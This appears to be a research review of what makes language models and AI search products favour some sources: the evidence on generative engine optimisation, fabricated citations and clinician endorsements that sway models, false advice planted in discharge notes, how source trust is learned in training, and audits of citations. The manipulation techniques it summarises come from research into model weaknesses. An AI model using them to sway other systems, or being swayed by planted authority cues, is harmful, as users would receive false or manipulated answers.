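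These percentages are relative, so a 22 per cent improvement would raise a page's share of an answer from 20 per cent to 24.4 per cent. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a critical survey of the field, rejects the popular claim that GEO increases visibility by 40 per cent, because that figure is the highest relative gain on one measure in one set-up. The gains may also have little to do with authority. A statistic or quotation gives the model something specific to repeat, so it could increase a page's share of the answer even if the page's apparent expertise had no effect on the model.

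Later tests were less favourable. *C-SEO Bench* (2025), which covers several tasks and subject areas, found most such edits largely ineffective. Moving a page to a better position in the model's input, the aim of traditional search engine optimisation, helped significantly more. The edits also helped less as more pages adopted them, which is to be expected because the pages compete for shares of a single answer. If five pages each supply a fifth of the answer and all add quotations with equal success, each still supplies a fifth.

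Most of this research also keeps the set of retrieved pages fixed, as *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) points out. It therefore can't show whether an edit helps a page reach the answering model. Extra references could even make a page less likely to be retrieved, since BM25 lowers the scores of longer passages unless the added words match the query. The critical survey reports low confidence that any honest edit durably makes pages easier to find across several search services.

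### Expert tone and confidence

There is weaker evidence that an expert tone sways models than that references do. Wan and colleagues' technical and objective rewrites didn't make passages more convincing, and Yin and colleagues combined scholarly jargon with fake citations, so neither experiment shows that an expert tone works by itself. Tone may matter more in retrieval. In *Writing Style Matters*, Cao (2025) found that most of the embedding models tested favour informal and emotional writing less than other styles.

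Confident wording also has little effect in these experiments. It didn't raise the win rate of web passages with 2023 models, and the judges tested in 2026 chose the correct answer at least 92 per cent of the time even when researchers made it sound hesitant and the incorrect one sound certain. The 2026 test used questions with clear factual answers, though, and confidence might matter more when a judge can't tell which answer is right.

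### False advice in clinical notes

The largest reported difference concerns clinical documents. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2026, *The Lancet Digital Health*) tested whether models accept false medical claims from three kinds of text. According to *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press release from Mount Sinai, the lead researchers' institution, these were real hospital discharge notes with one fabricated recommendation added, health myths from Reddit, and 300 short clinical scenarios written by doctors. One altered note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk.

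Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that the models accepted the false claim in 46.1 per cent of cases when it appeared in hospital notes and 8.9 per cent when it appeared in Reddit posts. The rate across all three kinds of text was about 32 per cent, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). Both reports give the number of models as 20, while the press release gives it as nine. GPT-4o accepted 10.6 per cent of all the false claims, and some other models accepted more than 60 per cent.

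Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, concludes that the way a claim is written matters more to these models than whether it is correct. The comparison can't establish that, because the notes and the posts contained different claims. The Reddit myths included putting garlic in the rectum, which is easier to reject than advice to drink a glass of milk. The models' training data may also have included popular myths along with their rebuttals.

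The false claims were probably harder to spot in the notes, too. According to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, a summary in the trade press, the standard prompt asked models to identify incorrect or fabricated information. In a discharge note, they had to find one false recommendation in an otherwise genuine document, whereas each Reddit post was chosen because it contained a myth. A model that missed the recommendation would be counted as accepting it. The doctors' short scenarios also had a low acceptance rate, so a clinical subject alone doesn't explain the result for the notes. A cleaner experiment would put the same false sentence into a discharge note and a forum post of equal length.

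The study's test of credentials is more informative because it holds the content fixed. When the prompt added that an experienced senior clinician endorsed a false claim, models accepted it more often in the hospital notes and the short scenarios, but not noticeably more often in the Reddit posts. Adding that many people supported the claim lowered acceptance by almost 20 points on average.

### Which cues have the best support?

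All of these cues are easy to imitate, and a model often can't check them from the text alone. Their effects are also hard to study separately, because adding one cue usually changes the text in other ways. An invented study adds apparent evidence as well as a scholarly look, and putting a false claim in a hospital note surrounds it with true ones.

The evidence is strongest that made-up references sway models acting as judges. They had clear effects on several models from 2024, and accuracy was low in all three newer ones. In question answering, though, references didn't help web passages and sometimes made models doubt true claims. One large study found that a stated endorsement by a senior clinician sways models, but it covered only medicine. The evidence for document format is weaker, because the hospital notes and Reddit posts that showed a 37-point gap also contained different claims.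 Confident wording has had little effect in tests, and no test on answering models has yet separated expert tone from other changes to the text.

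## Where do language models' source preferences come from?

Language models probably learn much of their preference for particular publishers during pretraining, when they learn to predict the next word of a text. In experiments with invented sources, models learned which source was more reliable and then absorbed more of its claims. But these experiments used far less text than real pretraining and no real outlets, so they can't explain why a model ranks CNN above Fox News. Post-training also matters, because two models built on the same base model can differ greatly in how strongly they favour some outlets.

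### Why a model would distinguish sources at all

To predict the next word well, a model needs some idea of where a text comes from. *Steerable by Design* (2026) illustrates this with a training corpus drawn only from Wikipedia and Reddit:

P(next word | text so far) = Σ P(next word | text so far, source) × P(source | text so far)

Suppose that a text must come from either Wikipedia or Reddit, and that "The capital of Australia is" continues with "Canberra" 95 per cent of the time on Wikipedia and 70 per cent of the time on Reddit (both figures invented). The model should weight each figure by how likely that source is, given the preceding text. If Wikipedia is 90 per cent likely, "Canberra" should get a probability of 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.70, or about 0.93. If the text reads more like Reddit and Wikipedia is only 20 per cent likely, the probability falls to 0.75.

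Training therefore rewards a model for keeping track of sources, but that alone doesn't teach it to trust some sources more than others. A model can learn to predict what Reddit users will write without treating their claims as false. To trust one source over another, it must also learn that the first source's claims are a better guide to the rest of its training text.

### How often an outlet appears

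Khan and colleagues concluded that how often an outlet's name appears near the language of good journalism in training data doesn't alone explain how models rank it. Their prompts asked about "journalistic standards", so they searched ten widely used pretraining corpora for documents that contain both this phrase and an outlet's name. Fox News appeared with the phrase more often than CNN or the BBC did, but the models ranked Fox News low and the other two high.

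The test is limited partly because the developers haven't published these models' training data. Khan and colleagues had to assume that it overlaps with the public corpora, and the counts varied substantially from one corpus to another. The counts also treat praise and criticism alike. An article accusing Fox News of violating journalistic standards adds one to Fox News's count, so a poor reputation could produce both a high count and a low rank.

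Raw counts also don't account for how often an outlet appears overall. One outlet might appear in a million documents, 500 of which contain the phrase, while another appears in 10,000, 100 of which contain it. The first has five times the count, but the phrase is 20 times as common in documents that mention the second. Counts may also miss the trust people show in a newspaper by citing it without mentioning its standards.

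Models could have learned outlets' reputations from what people write about them. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports a correlation between the credibility that vision-language models (which process images as well as text) assign to eight news outlets and the outlets' ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. We would expect this if models had learned reputations, but they could also have reached similar judgements by learning which outlets' claims agree with other text.

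### Learning which source is reliable

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model can learn a source's reliability from training text alone. They fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, in two stages:

1. They replaced the names of famous people with random strings, so that Cleopatra might become "xyz" and Socrates "abc".
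2. They wrote definitions linking each string to a person. Every definition began with one of two tags, here called R and U, which were also random strings.
3. In the first stage, the model read definitions along with questions and answers about the same people. The answers always fitted the R definitions (xyz was a queen) and never fitted the U definitions (abc lived in the UK).
4. In the second stage, the model read only new definitions of other people, some tagged R and some tagged U.
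5. The researchers then asked questions about these new people.

All the new definitions were correct, so a model that ignored the tags would have done equally well on both kinds. But the model answered more questions correctly about people whose definitions had the R tag. The tags had no meaning of their own, so this must come from the first stage. The difference was small, but it also appeared in Llama 2, GPT-Neo and T5.

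The researchers then made the tags less reliable. When R definitions were right only half the time, the model didn't distinguish between the tags. When R definitions were right 95 per cent of the time and U definitions 5 per cent, the tag outweighed the evidence about individual definitions. The model absorbed false R definitions more than true U definitions, even though the training questions contradicted the false ones.

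The effect first became noticeable at one billion parameters and grew with model size. Khan and colleagues also found stronger preferences in larger models, though this may only be because larger models know more about the outlets.

One puzzling result is that, when asked directly for the person's name, the model did better on definitions with a completely new tag than on those tagged R. It may have learned to discount definitions tagged U more than to favour those tagged R. When the model trained on all the data in a single stage, it did better on those tagged R.

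The researchers' main hypothesis is that learning an R definition does more to improve the model's answers than learning a U definition. Their evidence comes from gradients, the changes to a model's weights that each training example would produce. After the first stage, gradients for R definitions were more similar to those for questions about the same person than gradients for U definitions were. The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the model's activations while it processed a question, but these couldn't identify the tag on the relevant definition. So the model probably doesn't retrieve the source when it answers. More likely, the source affected how much the model learned from the definition.

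*Taken out of context* (2023) describes a similar experiment with more natural labels. Two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of 60 fictional chatbots. For 40 of them, the training text also contained unlabelled descriptions that showed which outlet was right. The researchers then asked GPT-3 to describe the other 20:

| TechNews right about | Answers that matched TechNews |
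|---|---|
| 50% of chatbots | 60% |
| 75% of chatbots | 92% |
| 90% of chatbots | 100% |
| 100% of chatbots | 98% |

In the second row, the model followed TechNews more often than TechNews was right. This is sensible when the model has no other evidence. If an outlet is right 75 per cent of the time, always following it gives 75 per cent correct answers, while following it 75 per cent of the time gives only 62.5 per cent (0.75² + 0.25²).

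*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets both experiments as cases in which models infer a source's reliability from facts scattered across their training data.

### Agreement with the majority

The same process may explain some preferences that models already have. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on conflicting biographies of 1,000 fictional people. For each person, five biographies in one style gave one set of facts and five in another style gave a different set. The researchers then measured how often the model assigned a higher probability to the facts from each style:

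| Styles compared | Facts from the first style favoured |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% |
| Scientific report and social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media and novel | 50.2% |

The model also favoured facts from correctly spelled biographies over those from badly spelled ones, in 59.5 per cent of cases. Three other models, including two Chinese ones, also preferred newspaper style to social media style, and this preference increased with model size in the Pythia family.

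Li and colleagues propose that language models' source preferences come from learning which features of a text go with claims that agree with the rest of the training data. They tested the idea by starting some biographies with "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper. The newspapers formed two groups that always contradicted each other. For some people, additional biographies without a source supported one group more than the other. When these biographies supported the two groups equally, the model showed almost no preference between them. When they supported one group nine to one, the model favoured that group's claims about people who had no additional biographies.

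The same method also changed preferences for style. Equal support for newspaper-style and novel-style biographies erased the original preference for newspaper style, and nine-to-one support for novel style reversed it. A preference learned in pretraining can therefore change with fairly little further training, at least on invented facts.

However, sources can agree and still be wrong. If nine websites repeat a medical myth and one corrects it, a model that learns from agreement would come to trust the correcting site less. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that common misunderstandings and conspiracy theories could mislead models in this way. Someone might also be able to raise an outlet's standing by publishing many pages that agree with it.

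All three studies measure what a model learns during training, so they don't test whether it would also favour the reliable source when two labelled documents conflict in a prompt, as in an AI search system. The labels also came at the start of each claim, where they are easy to use. When Li and colleagues put the newspaper's name at the end of each biography, the model's internal representations no longer separated the two groups.

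### Training with web addresses

In real pretraining data, the source is often harder to identify. Converting web pages to plain text removes their URLs and, as *MAPLE* (2026) points out, the information about region and outlet in those URLs. The model then has to learn about an outlet from mentions in the text.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the site's address before each document for the first 90 per cent of training, then left it out for the last 10 per cent so that the model would also work without it. A model of 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average score of a standard model trained on 240 billion.

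After such training, an address in the prompt affects the quality of the answers. On a test of common-sense questions, the model scored 54.7 per cent without an address, 60.9 per cent with the address of the trivia site Fact Monster, and 53.6 per cent with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive content. This fits the formula for Wikipedia and Reddit, because the address determines which source's text the model continues. It doesn't show that the model would rely on a document from Fact Monster over one from 4chan.

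The gain in training efficiency doesn't show that either. When Gao and colleagues replaced each address with a random string, the model's average score didn't change, so the model only needed a marker showing which documents came from the same site. Short topic descriptions written by another model worked almost as well. Gao and colleagues suggest two explanations but didn't test them. The model may have learned which sites were most useful, or grouping the documents may have helped it organise the information in them.

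Later results are mixed. *MAPLE* finds a modest but consistent benefit from keeping information about origin in news text, and suggests that most of the benefit comes from the web address. *KoCo* (2026) replaces addresses with descriptions of a text's source and role, which can, for example, distinguish a lasting physics theorem from a passing opinion on social media. Conditioning the model on reliable sources then improved its score on TruthfulQA. But *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) finds that training with such information makes models worse at inferring from a short passage what kind of text they are reading. These models might therefore do worse on short passages with no source label.

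### Pretraining or post-training?

Khan and colleagues compared two models built on Llama 3.1 8B. One was Meta's own instruction-tuned version. The other was DeepSeek's version, fine-tuned on reasoning written by its model DeepSeek-R1. They also tested a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained in a similar way. The table shows how strongly each model distinguished between sources when choosing stories, papers or products (0 means no preference, and a strict ranking gives about 29):

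| Model | News, by political leaning | News, by region | Journals | Shops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's version | 19.0 | 14.6 | 6.9 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek's version | 4.1 | 0.6 | 10.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, standard version | 21.1 | 19.2 | 7.7 | 6.1 |
| Qwen 7B, DeepSeek's version | 16.3 | 12.4 | 8.6 | 3.1 |

Khan and colleagues conclude from the Llama pair that different post-training can produce different preferences. DeepSeek's Llama showed almost no preference between news outlets when choosing stories, although it distinguished between journals more strongly than Meta's version did. It still had some information about the outlets, since it scored 21.3 when asked directly to rank the set balanced by political leaning, against 28.4 for Meta's version. Post-training may therefore have changed how much the model uses its information about outlets, though greater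 position bias could also explain its low scores when choosing stories.

The two DeepSeek models differ considerably from each other, which suggests that the base model also matters. This comparison is looser because the two Qwen models may not share exactly the same base.

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated the two influences more carefully, but they studied cognitive biases, not source preferences. One example is the framing effect, in which a 90 per cent survival rate sounds better than a 10 per cent death rate. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on their own instruction data and, separately, on each other's. They repeated each combination three times, giving 12 models, and measured 32 biases in each.

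Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. Grouping the models by pretraining scored 0.104 on a scale from −1 to 1, where higher values mean more distinct groups. Grouping them by instruction data scored 0.028, and grouping them at random scored 0.014. Even the pretraining groups were therefore not very distinct. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, which could account for some of the effect, but the same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

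These findings are compatible with those of Khan and colleagues. Itzhak and colleagues tested models for belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On one measure, OLMo and T5 both scored close to zero before instruction tuning. Afterwards, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the researchers swapped the instruction data, most versions were still biased in the same direction. Instruction tuning brought out the bias, but pretraining largely determined its direction. If source preferences work the same way, pretraining could supply the ranking of outlets, and post-training could determine how strongly that ranking affects the model's choices.

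Human feedback could also contribute. In many forms of post-training, people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. If raters favour answers that look authoritative, the model may learn to favour other texts that look authoritative too. Itzhak and colleagues studied only instruction tuning, and the two Llama models differ in too many respects to isolate the effect of human feedback.

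### Which causes have experiments shown?

The explanation with the best experimental evidence is that models learn source preferences from how often a source agrees with other training text. When researchers changed how often an invented source agreed with the other text, the amount models learned from it also changed. Results from the two Llama models are good evidence that post-training can change the strength of source preferences, but they don't show which part of post-training is responsible.

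It is still only an inference that models favour real outlets because of agreement between sources. Khan and colleagues suggest that models with strong preferences may rank sources alike because they share web data. From that data, models could learn the same record of agreement, but they could also learn the same opinions about outlets. Similar post-training might also explain some of the resemblance, especially where one developer trains its models on another's output.

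## What do AI search products cite in practice?

AI search products cite a few well-known sites repeatedly and many others only once or twice. In a 2026 audit of four products, a detector classed about 16 per cent of the cited pages as machine-written. Two products may answer the same question from almost entirely different pages. Audits show which sources users receive, but seldom why. The cause with the best evidence is that some publishers block AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, which has little to do with the model's preferences.

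### Machine-written pages among the citations

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) used a program to enter 712 English questions into the public websites of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The 432 questions on politics and health came from Search Arena, a collection of real conversations with AI search systems, and the 280 on the environment were ones users had asked a climate chatbot.

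The four products cited 26,266 different pages from 7,675 sites. Allaham and Diakopoulos extracted the text of 19,154 pages (the others included PDFs, videos and deleted pages) and ran it through Pangram, an AI-text detector. It rated 3,056 pages, or 16.0 per cent, as likely or highly likely to be AI-generated. If none of the unchecked pages were AI-generated, the share of all cited pages would be 11.6 per cent.

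| Product | Cited pages flagged as AI-generated | Citations that went to its top 25 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 27.8% | 15.6% |
| Gemini | 14.7% | 27.9% |
| Perplexity | 9.4% | 31.6% |
| ChatGPT | 7.3% | 29.9% |

The paper doesn't make clear which pages these percentages are shares of. ChatGPT's figure, for example, seems to include pages without extracted text. Copilot's lead is large enough that it would still rank first if the percentages were calculated consistently, but the order of Perplexity and ChatGPT might change.

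The flagged share was 16.3 per cent for health, 13.3 per cent for the environment and 11.1 per cent for politics. The paper's introduction puts the environment first, but that is true only of the number of flagged pages. The three topic counts add up to 3,633, so they must include some pages more than once. The pattern also varies by product. Dividing the paper's counts by all the pages each product cited gives Copilot 32 per cent for health, 26 for the environment and 22 for politics, and ChatGPT 6, 9 and 5 per cent.

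Most flagged pages came from sites that the products rarely cited. Two-thirds of the 1,754 sites with a flagged page had only one such page. Some small sites seem to publish only pages of this kind. Pangram flagged all 62 cited pages from iere.org and all 41 from biologyinsights.com, compared with 15 of 1,180 from English Wikipedia. Copilot relied less on its most-cited sites than the other products did, which may partly explain its high share of flagged pages.

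### The detector's errors

Pangram is a classifier trained on a large set of human-written and machine-written texts. Allaham and Diakopoulos first tested it on 200 human-written texts from before 2022 and 200 texts by recent models, and it classified all of them correctly. They then collected 105 articles from seven news and lifestyle sites that journalists had reported as AI-generated. If all 105 were machine-written, Pangram missed 31.4 per cent of them. Another detector, GPTZero, missed about as many, but the two classified 19 articles differently.

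If p is the true share of machine-written pages, then

flagged share = p × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate

If the detector misses 31.4 per cent of machine-written texts and raises no false alarms, a flagged share of 16 per cent implies a true share of about 23 per cent. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 1.5 per cent could still produce no false alarms in 200 texts. At that rate, and with no misses, the true share would be about 15 per cent. The published figure is more likely to be too low than too high, assuming the cited pages resemble the test texts. Nobody has tested the detector on government sites or commercial health pages. Pangram also can't distinguish a page written by a machine from one that a person corrected with AI.

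### Does 16 per cent show a preference?

A citation count shows a preference only in comparison with the pages a product could have cited. If b is the machine-written share of those pages, products cite machine-written pages at

(0.16 / 0.84) / (b / (1 − b))

times the rate of human-written ones. This is 3.6 if b is 5 per cent, 1 if b is 16 per cent and 0.44 if b is 30 per cent. The same audit result could therefore reflect a strong preference for machine-written pages or a strong tendency to avoid them. In the pool-contamination experiment the researchers set b themselves, but for these 712 questions it is unknown.

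A study by Kakimov and colleagues, summarised in *User First Intelligence* (2026), comes closer to measuring a preference. It examined AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results, for questions about subjects such as health and money. The summaries cited AI-generated documents more often than human-written ones even after the researchers controlled for search rank, so ranking can't be the whole explanation. But the study didn't compare matched pairs of documents, so the AI-generated ones may have answered the questions more directly.

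### Encyclopedias, official sites and forums

English Wikipedia was the most-cited site in the audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos, with 3.6 per cent of citations, followed by PubMed Central, a US government archive of research papers (3.3), the academic publisher ScienceDirect (2.1), Reddit (1.6) and the US Environmental Protection Agency (1.4). The top 25 sites together received 23.8 per cent of citations.

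Government sites received a third of the citations within that top 25, but this share overstates reliance on official sources because nearly half of these citations went to PubMed Central and PubMed, which hold scientific research rather than official statements. The choice of topics also matters, because questions about health and climate are likely to produce citations to research and environmental agencies.

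### News outlets

News made up only 9 per cent of the 366,087 citations that Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, took from Search Arena. The conversations date from March to May 2025 and cover 12 models from three providers. To measure concentration, he used the Gini index:

G = Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n² × average)

In this formula, n is the number of outlets, xᵢ is the number of citations to outlet i, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of outlets. G is 0 if all outlets receive the same number of citations, and it approaches 1 if a few receive nearly all of them. For four outlets with 1, 1, 1 and 7 citations, G is 0.45.

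| Provider | Most-cited outlet | Share of top 20 outlets | Gini | Left-leaning | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reuters, 22.8% | 67.3% | 0.83 | 14.5% | 0.3% |
| Google | indiatimes.com, 4.3% | 31.9% | 0.69 | 26.3% | 0.8% |
| Perplexity | BBC, 3.2% | 28.5% | 0.77 | 23.6% | 1.2% |

Perplexity's news citations have a higher Gini index than Google's, even though its top 20 outlets receive a smaller share of them. Perplexity cited 1,430 outlets to Google's 881, and the many it cited only once or twice raise its index. The Gini index alone is therefore a poor way to compare products.

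An outlet counts as right-leaning here if the people who shared it on Twitter were mainly registered Republicans, and as left-leaning if they were mainly registered Democrats. Yang calls the result a pronounced liberal bias, and it resembles the results of laboratory tests of outlet preference. But he had no count of the relevant articles each side had published. Audits of ordinary Google searches had also already found a lean to the left, so much of the pattern could come from the search engines that the products use.

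The language of a question also affects which outlets chatbots cite. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots in February 2026 with 2,100 questions in six languages, based on the day's BBC reports. For Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. They answered 79 per cent of the Hindi questions correctly, compared with 89 to 91 per cent in the other languages. One BBC Hindi article reported that Indians make up 7 per cent of the world's merchant sailors, while English-language sources gave 10 to 12 per cent, and the chatbots repeated the English figure.

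### Compared with ordinary search results

Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, sent 11,500 queries to Google in December 2025. They compared the pages listed in the first page of ordinary results, the AI Overview and the answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash. They measured overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of pages two lists share divided by the total number of distinct pages across them. Two lists of nine pages with three in common score 3/15, or 0.20. The average was 0.18 between AI Overviews and ordinary results, 0.16 between Gemini and ordinary results, and 0.11 between AI Overviews and Gemini. Repeated runs of the same product differed much less than the products differed from each other, so chance doesn't explain the low overlap.

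Many of the extra pages come from far down the ordinary ranking or from outside it. In *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) ran 4,706 queries in September 2025. On average, 53 per cent of the sites in an AI Overview weren't among Google's top 10 results and 27 per cent weren't among the top 100. When they repeated the queries two months apart, only 18 per cent of the AI Overview pages appeared both times, compared with 45 per cent for ordinary search, so any single audit describes only the time when it was run.

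Studies disagree on whether the AI summaries use better or worse sources than ordinary search. Grossman and colleagues found that ordinary search more often returned popular, government and educational sites, while both AI products more often returned sites that Google owns. For medical questions, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) similarly found more commercial health publishers in AI Overviews and more academic health systems and government services in ordinary results. But *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), which covers 55,393 trending queries from March and April 2026, reports that the sites in the summaries were more credible than those in the first-page results beside them. These findings may all be correct, since the three studies used different queries, dates and measures of quality.

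*Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) reports little overlap between the sites cited by Baidu, Google in Chinese and Google in English, although their answers to matched queries were similar in meaning. Comparing only the answers would therefore miss most of the difference in sources.

### Blocked crawlers

A website can list the crawlers it doesn't want in a file called robots.txt, but crawlers can ignore it. In *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025), about 75 per cent of the sampled publishers had blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) finds that reputable news sites block AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do. Blocking could therefore lower the quality of the pages available to AI search products, and perhaps raise the share written by machines, even if no retriever or model prefers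 low-quality or machine-written pages.

In October and November 2025 the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, put 100 news queries to four products and analysed more than 2,500 links. According to its report *Revealed* (2026), AI Overviews cited the BBC for 52.5 per cent of the queries that produced a summary and Perplexity cited it for 36 per cent, but ChatGPT and Gemini never cited it.

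Google owns two of these products, Gemini and AI Overviews. Tobitt (2026) explains in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands led by BBC* that a publisher could at that time opt out of Gemini without affecting its place in Google Search, but couldn't do the same for AI Overviews. The BBC was missing from Gemini's citations but was the top source in AI Overviews, which suggests that it had opted out of Gemini. OpenAI confirmed the reason for ChatGPT directly, in a reply quoted in City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*, saying that it respects the choice of publishers "like BBC News" to keep their content out.

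Suzgun and colleagues found the same gap a few months later. They drew every question from a BBC article, but GPT-5 cited the BBC in 0.2 per cent of its answers and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. Grok 4 cited it in 28.5 per cent, which they suggest may reflect looser crawling rather than better search. Models rank the BBC highly in laboratory tests, so a product can leave out an outlet that its model would favour.

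Blocking a crawler doesn't always prevent citation. The BBC also blocks Perplexity's crawler, yet it was Perplexity's most-cited news source. Tobitt reports that the internet company Cloudflare accused Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers, while Perplexity says it respects robots.txt and has told its outside suppliers to do the same. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They’re All Bad at Citing News* reports that several products seemed to bypass blocks, and that some cited syndicated or copied versions of articles.

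Evidence from larger samples is less clear. Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews were less likely to cite sites that block Google's AI crawler, even though the summaries could still use those sites' content. But sites that block the crawler may also differ from others in subject or size, which could explain the result. A stronger design would compare the change in a site's citations after it introduced a block with the change over the same period at sites that hadn't yet done so. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* does this for visits to publishers' websites, but not for citations.

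### Licensing deals

ChatGPT cited *The Guardian*, which has a licensing deal with OpenAI, in 58 per cent of its answers to IPPR's queries, more often than any other outlet. Gemini also cited it most, in 53 per cent of answers, so the OpenAI deal can't be the whole explanation. The BBC was missing from both products, so another large British outlet was likely to come first.

A marketing count has the same difficulty. OtterlyAI and PressRanger's *AI Licensing Deals Study* (2026) reports that pages from publishers with an OpenAI deal earned 48 per cent more citations on ChatGPT than pages from publishers without one. The study presents this as a reward for licensing. Yet the same publishers earned 46 per cent more across all seven platforms it covers, which suggests that OpenAI mostly signs deals with publishers that every product cites often. (The seven include ChatGPT, so the comparison isn't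 clean.)

The effects of licensing deals are also hard to separate from those of crawler blocking. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that some news outlets blocked the popular AI crawlers except the one run by their licensing partner. Such an outlet would appear more often in its partner's product than in others because the other companies' crawlers couldn't read its pages, even if the partner didn't rank it any higher.

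### Index, retriever or model?

The effect of a product's search index, the stored collection of pages it can search, is hard to isolate from outside. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) finds that ChatGPT's citations are similar in concentration to Bing's results but not to Google's, and links this to ChatGPT's reliance on Bing. This is weak evidence of the index's influence, because two products can be equally concentrated on different sites. Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews and Gemini share few pages even though both search through Google, so the search provider isn't the only factor.

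Yang found that models from the same provider cite news outlets in very similar proportions (similarities of 0.82 to 0.99, where 1 means identical proportions), while models from different providers are less similar (0.11 to 0.58). Either a shared search component or similar training would produce this pattern, and Yang writes that he cannot pinpoint the causes from his data.

To test how much the models could answer from training alone, Suzgun and colleagues switched search off. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions with five options fell from between 89 and 97 per cent to between 51 and 61 per cent. They also had three language models classify the chatbots' 1,497 errors. The classifiers attributed 71.5 per cent to finding no adequate source or using one with different details, and only 3.3 per cent to misreading the right source. This suggests that most errors arise during search, but they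 may still come from the model, because in these products it writes the search queries and chooses among the results.

An auditor needs to know which pages a model read but didn't cite to isolate the model's choice of sources. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) uses logs of real conversations to compare the pages models read with the pages they cited, and finds that the gap varies widely between model families. GPT-4o's logs showed almost no gap, apparently because they list only the pages it cited. When a company discloses only the cited pages, an outsider can't tell whether the model rejected an uncited page or never saw it.

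## Can a chosen weighting of sources replace the built-in one?

A chosen weighting of sources can replace much of the built-in one, most reliably when software outside the model applies it. Telling a model what to look for has worked better than telling it to disregard sources, which has achieved little. Training can teach a model to follow credibility labels, but the main evidence comes from models from 2023. Weighted rankings and lists of allowed sites don't rely on the model following instructions, but they need accurate source labels and sensible weights.

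### How large a change is needed?

Source weighting is a deliberate rule for how much each source should count in a system's answers. In an invented example, the residents of a town run an AI search service for questions about their area. When a national and a local newspaper disagree, the answering model picks the national paper's version 80 per cent of the time, and the residents want 40 per cent. In log-odds, the change is

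log(0.40 / 0.60) − log(0.80 / 0.20) = −0.405 − 1.386 = −1.79

The odds in favour of the national paper go from 4:1 to 2:3, so the residents have to divide them by six.

A uniform shift of this size would be enough only if the preference were equally strong on every question. Suppose the model picks the national paper 99 per cent of the time on half the questions and 61 per cent on the other half, which also averages 80. Dividing the odds by six gives 94 and 21 per cent, an average of about 57. The residents would need a stronger correction, and the model would still rarely pick the local paper on the first half.

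The retriever sets a separate limit. If it always returns the national paper but returns the local one for only 30 per cent of queries, no change to the answering model can raise the local paper's use above 30 per cent:

| Queries for which the retriever returns the local paper | Model picks it when both are there | Answers that use it |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 6% |
| 30% | 60% | 18% |
| 30% | 100% | 30% |
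| 100% | 60% | 60% |

The second row is what the residents would get if they corrected the model perfectly and left the retriever alone.

Real preferences can be stronger than this one. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, had 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, search the web for products, hotels and research papers. They then compared pairs of results in which one item met every requirement the other met, plus one more. When the model had no clear preference between the two sites, it chose the worse item 19 per cent of the time. It did so 68 per cent of the time when the worse item came from a site it favoured and the better one from a site it avoided, and 2 per cent of the time in the reverse case. These figures are medians, from comparisons in which the model chose exactly one of the two items. Compared with the neutral case, the odds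 of choosing the worse item were about nine times as high when the model favoured that item's site, and about one-eleventh as high when it favoured the better item's site. Some of this may reflect other differences between the sites' items, but the same item also did better when the researchers relabelled it as coming from a favoured site.

### Telling the model what to do

An instruction is the easiest way to change a preference, but its wording matters a great deal. When Khan and colleagues told models not to favour any news source, their choices between real articles hardly changed, and in some cases the models picked left-leaning and centrist articles even more often. But when GPT-4.1 Nano was asked to choose Amazon sellers by price, it picked the cheapest seller 70 per cent of the time, up from 48.4 per cent. Asking for fast delivery raised its choice of the fastest seller from 53.9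 to 69.3 per cent, although price then influenced its choices less.

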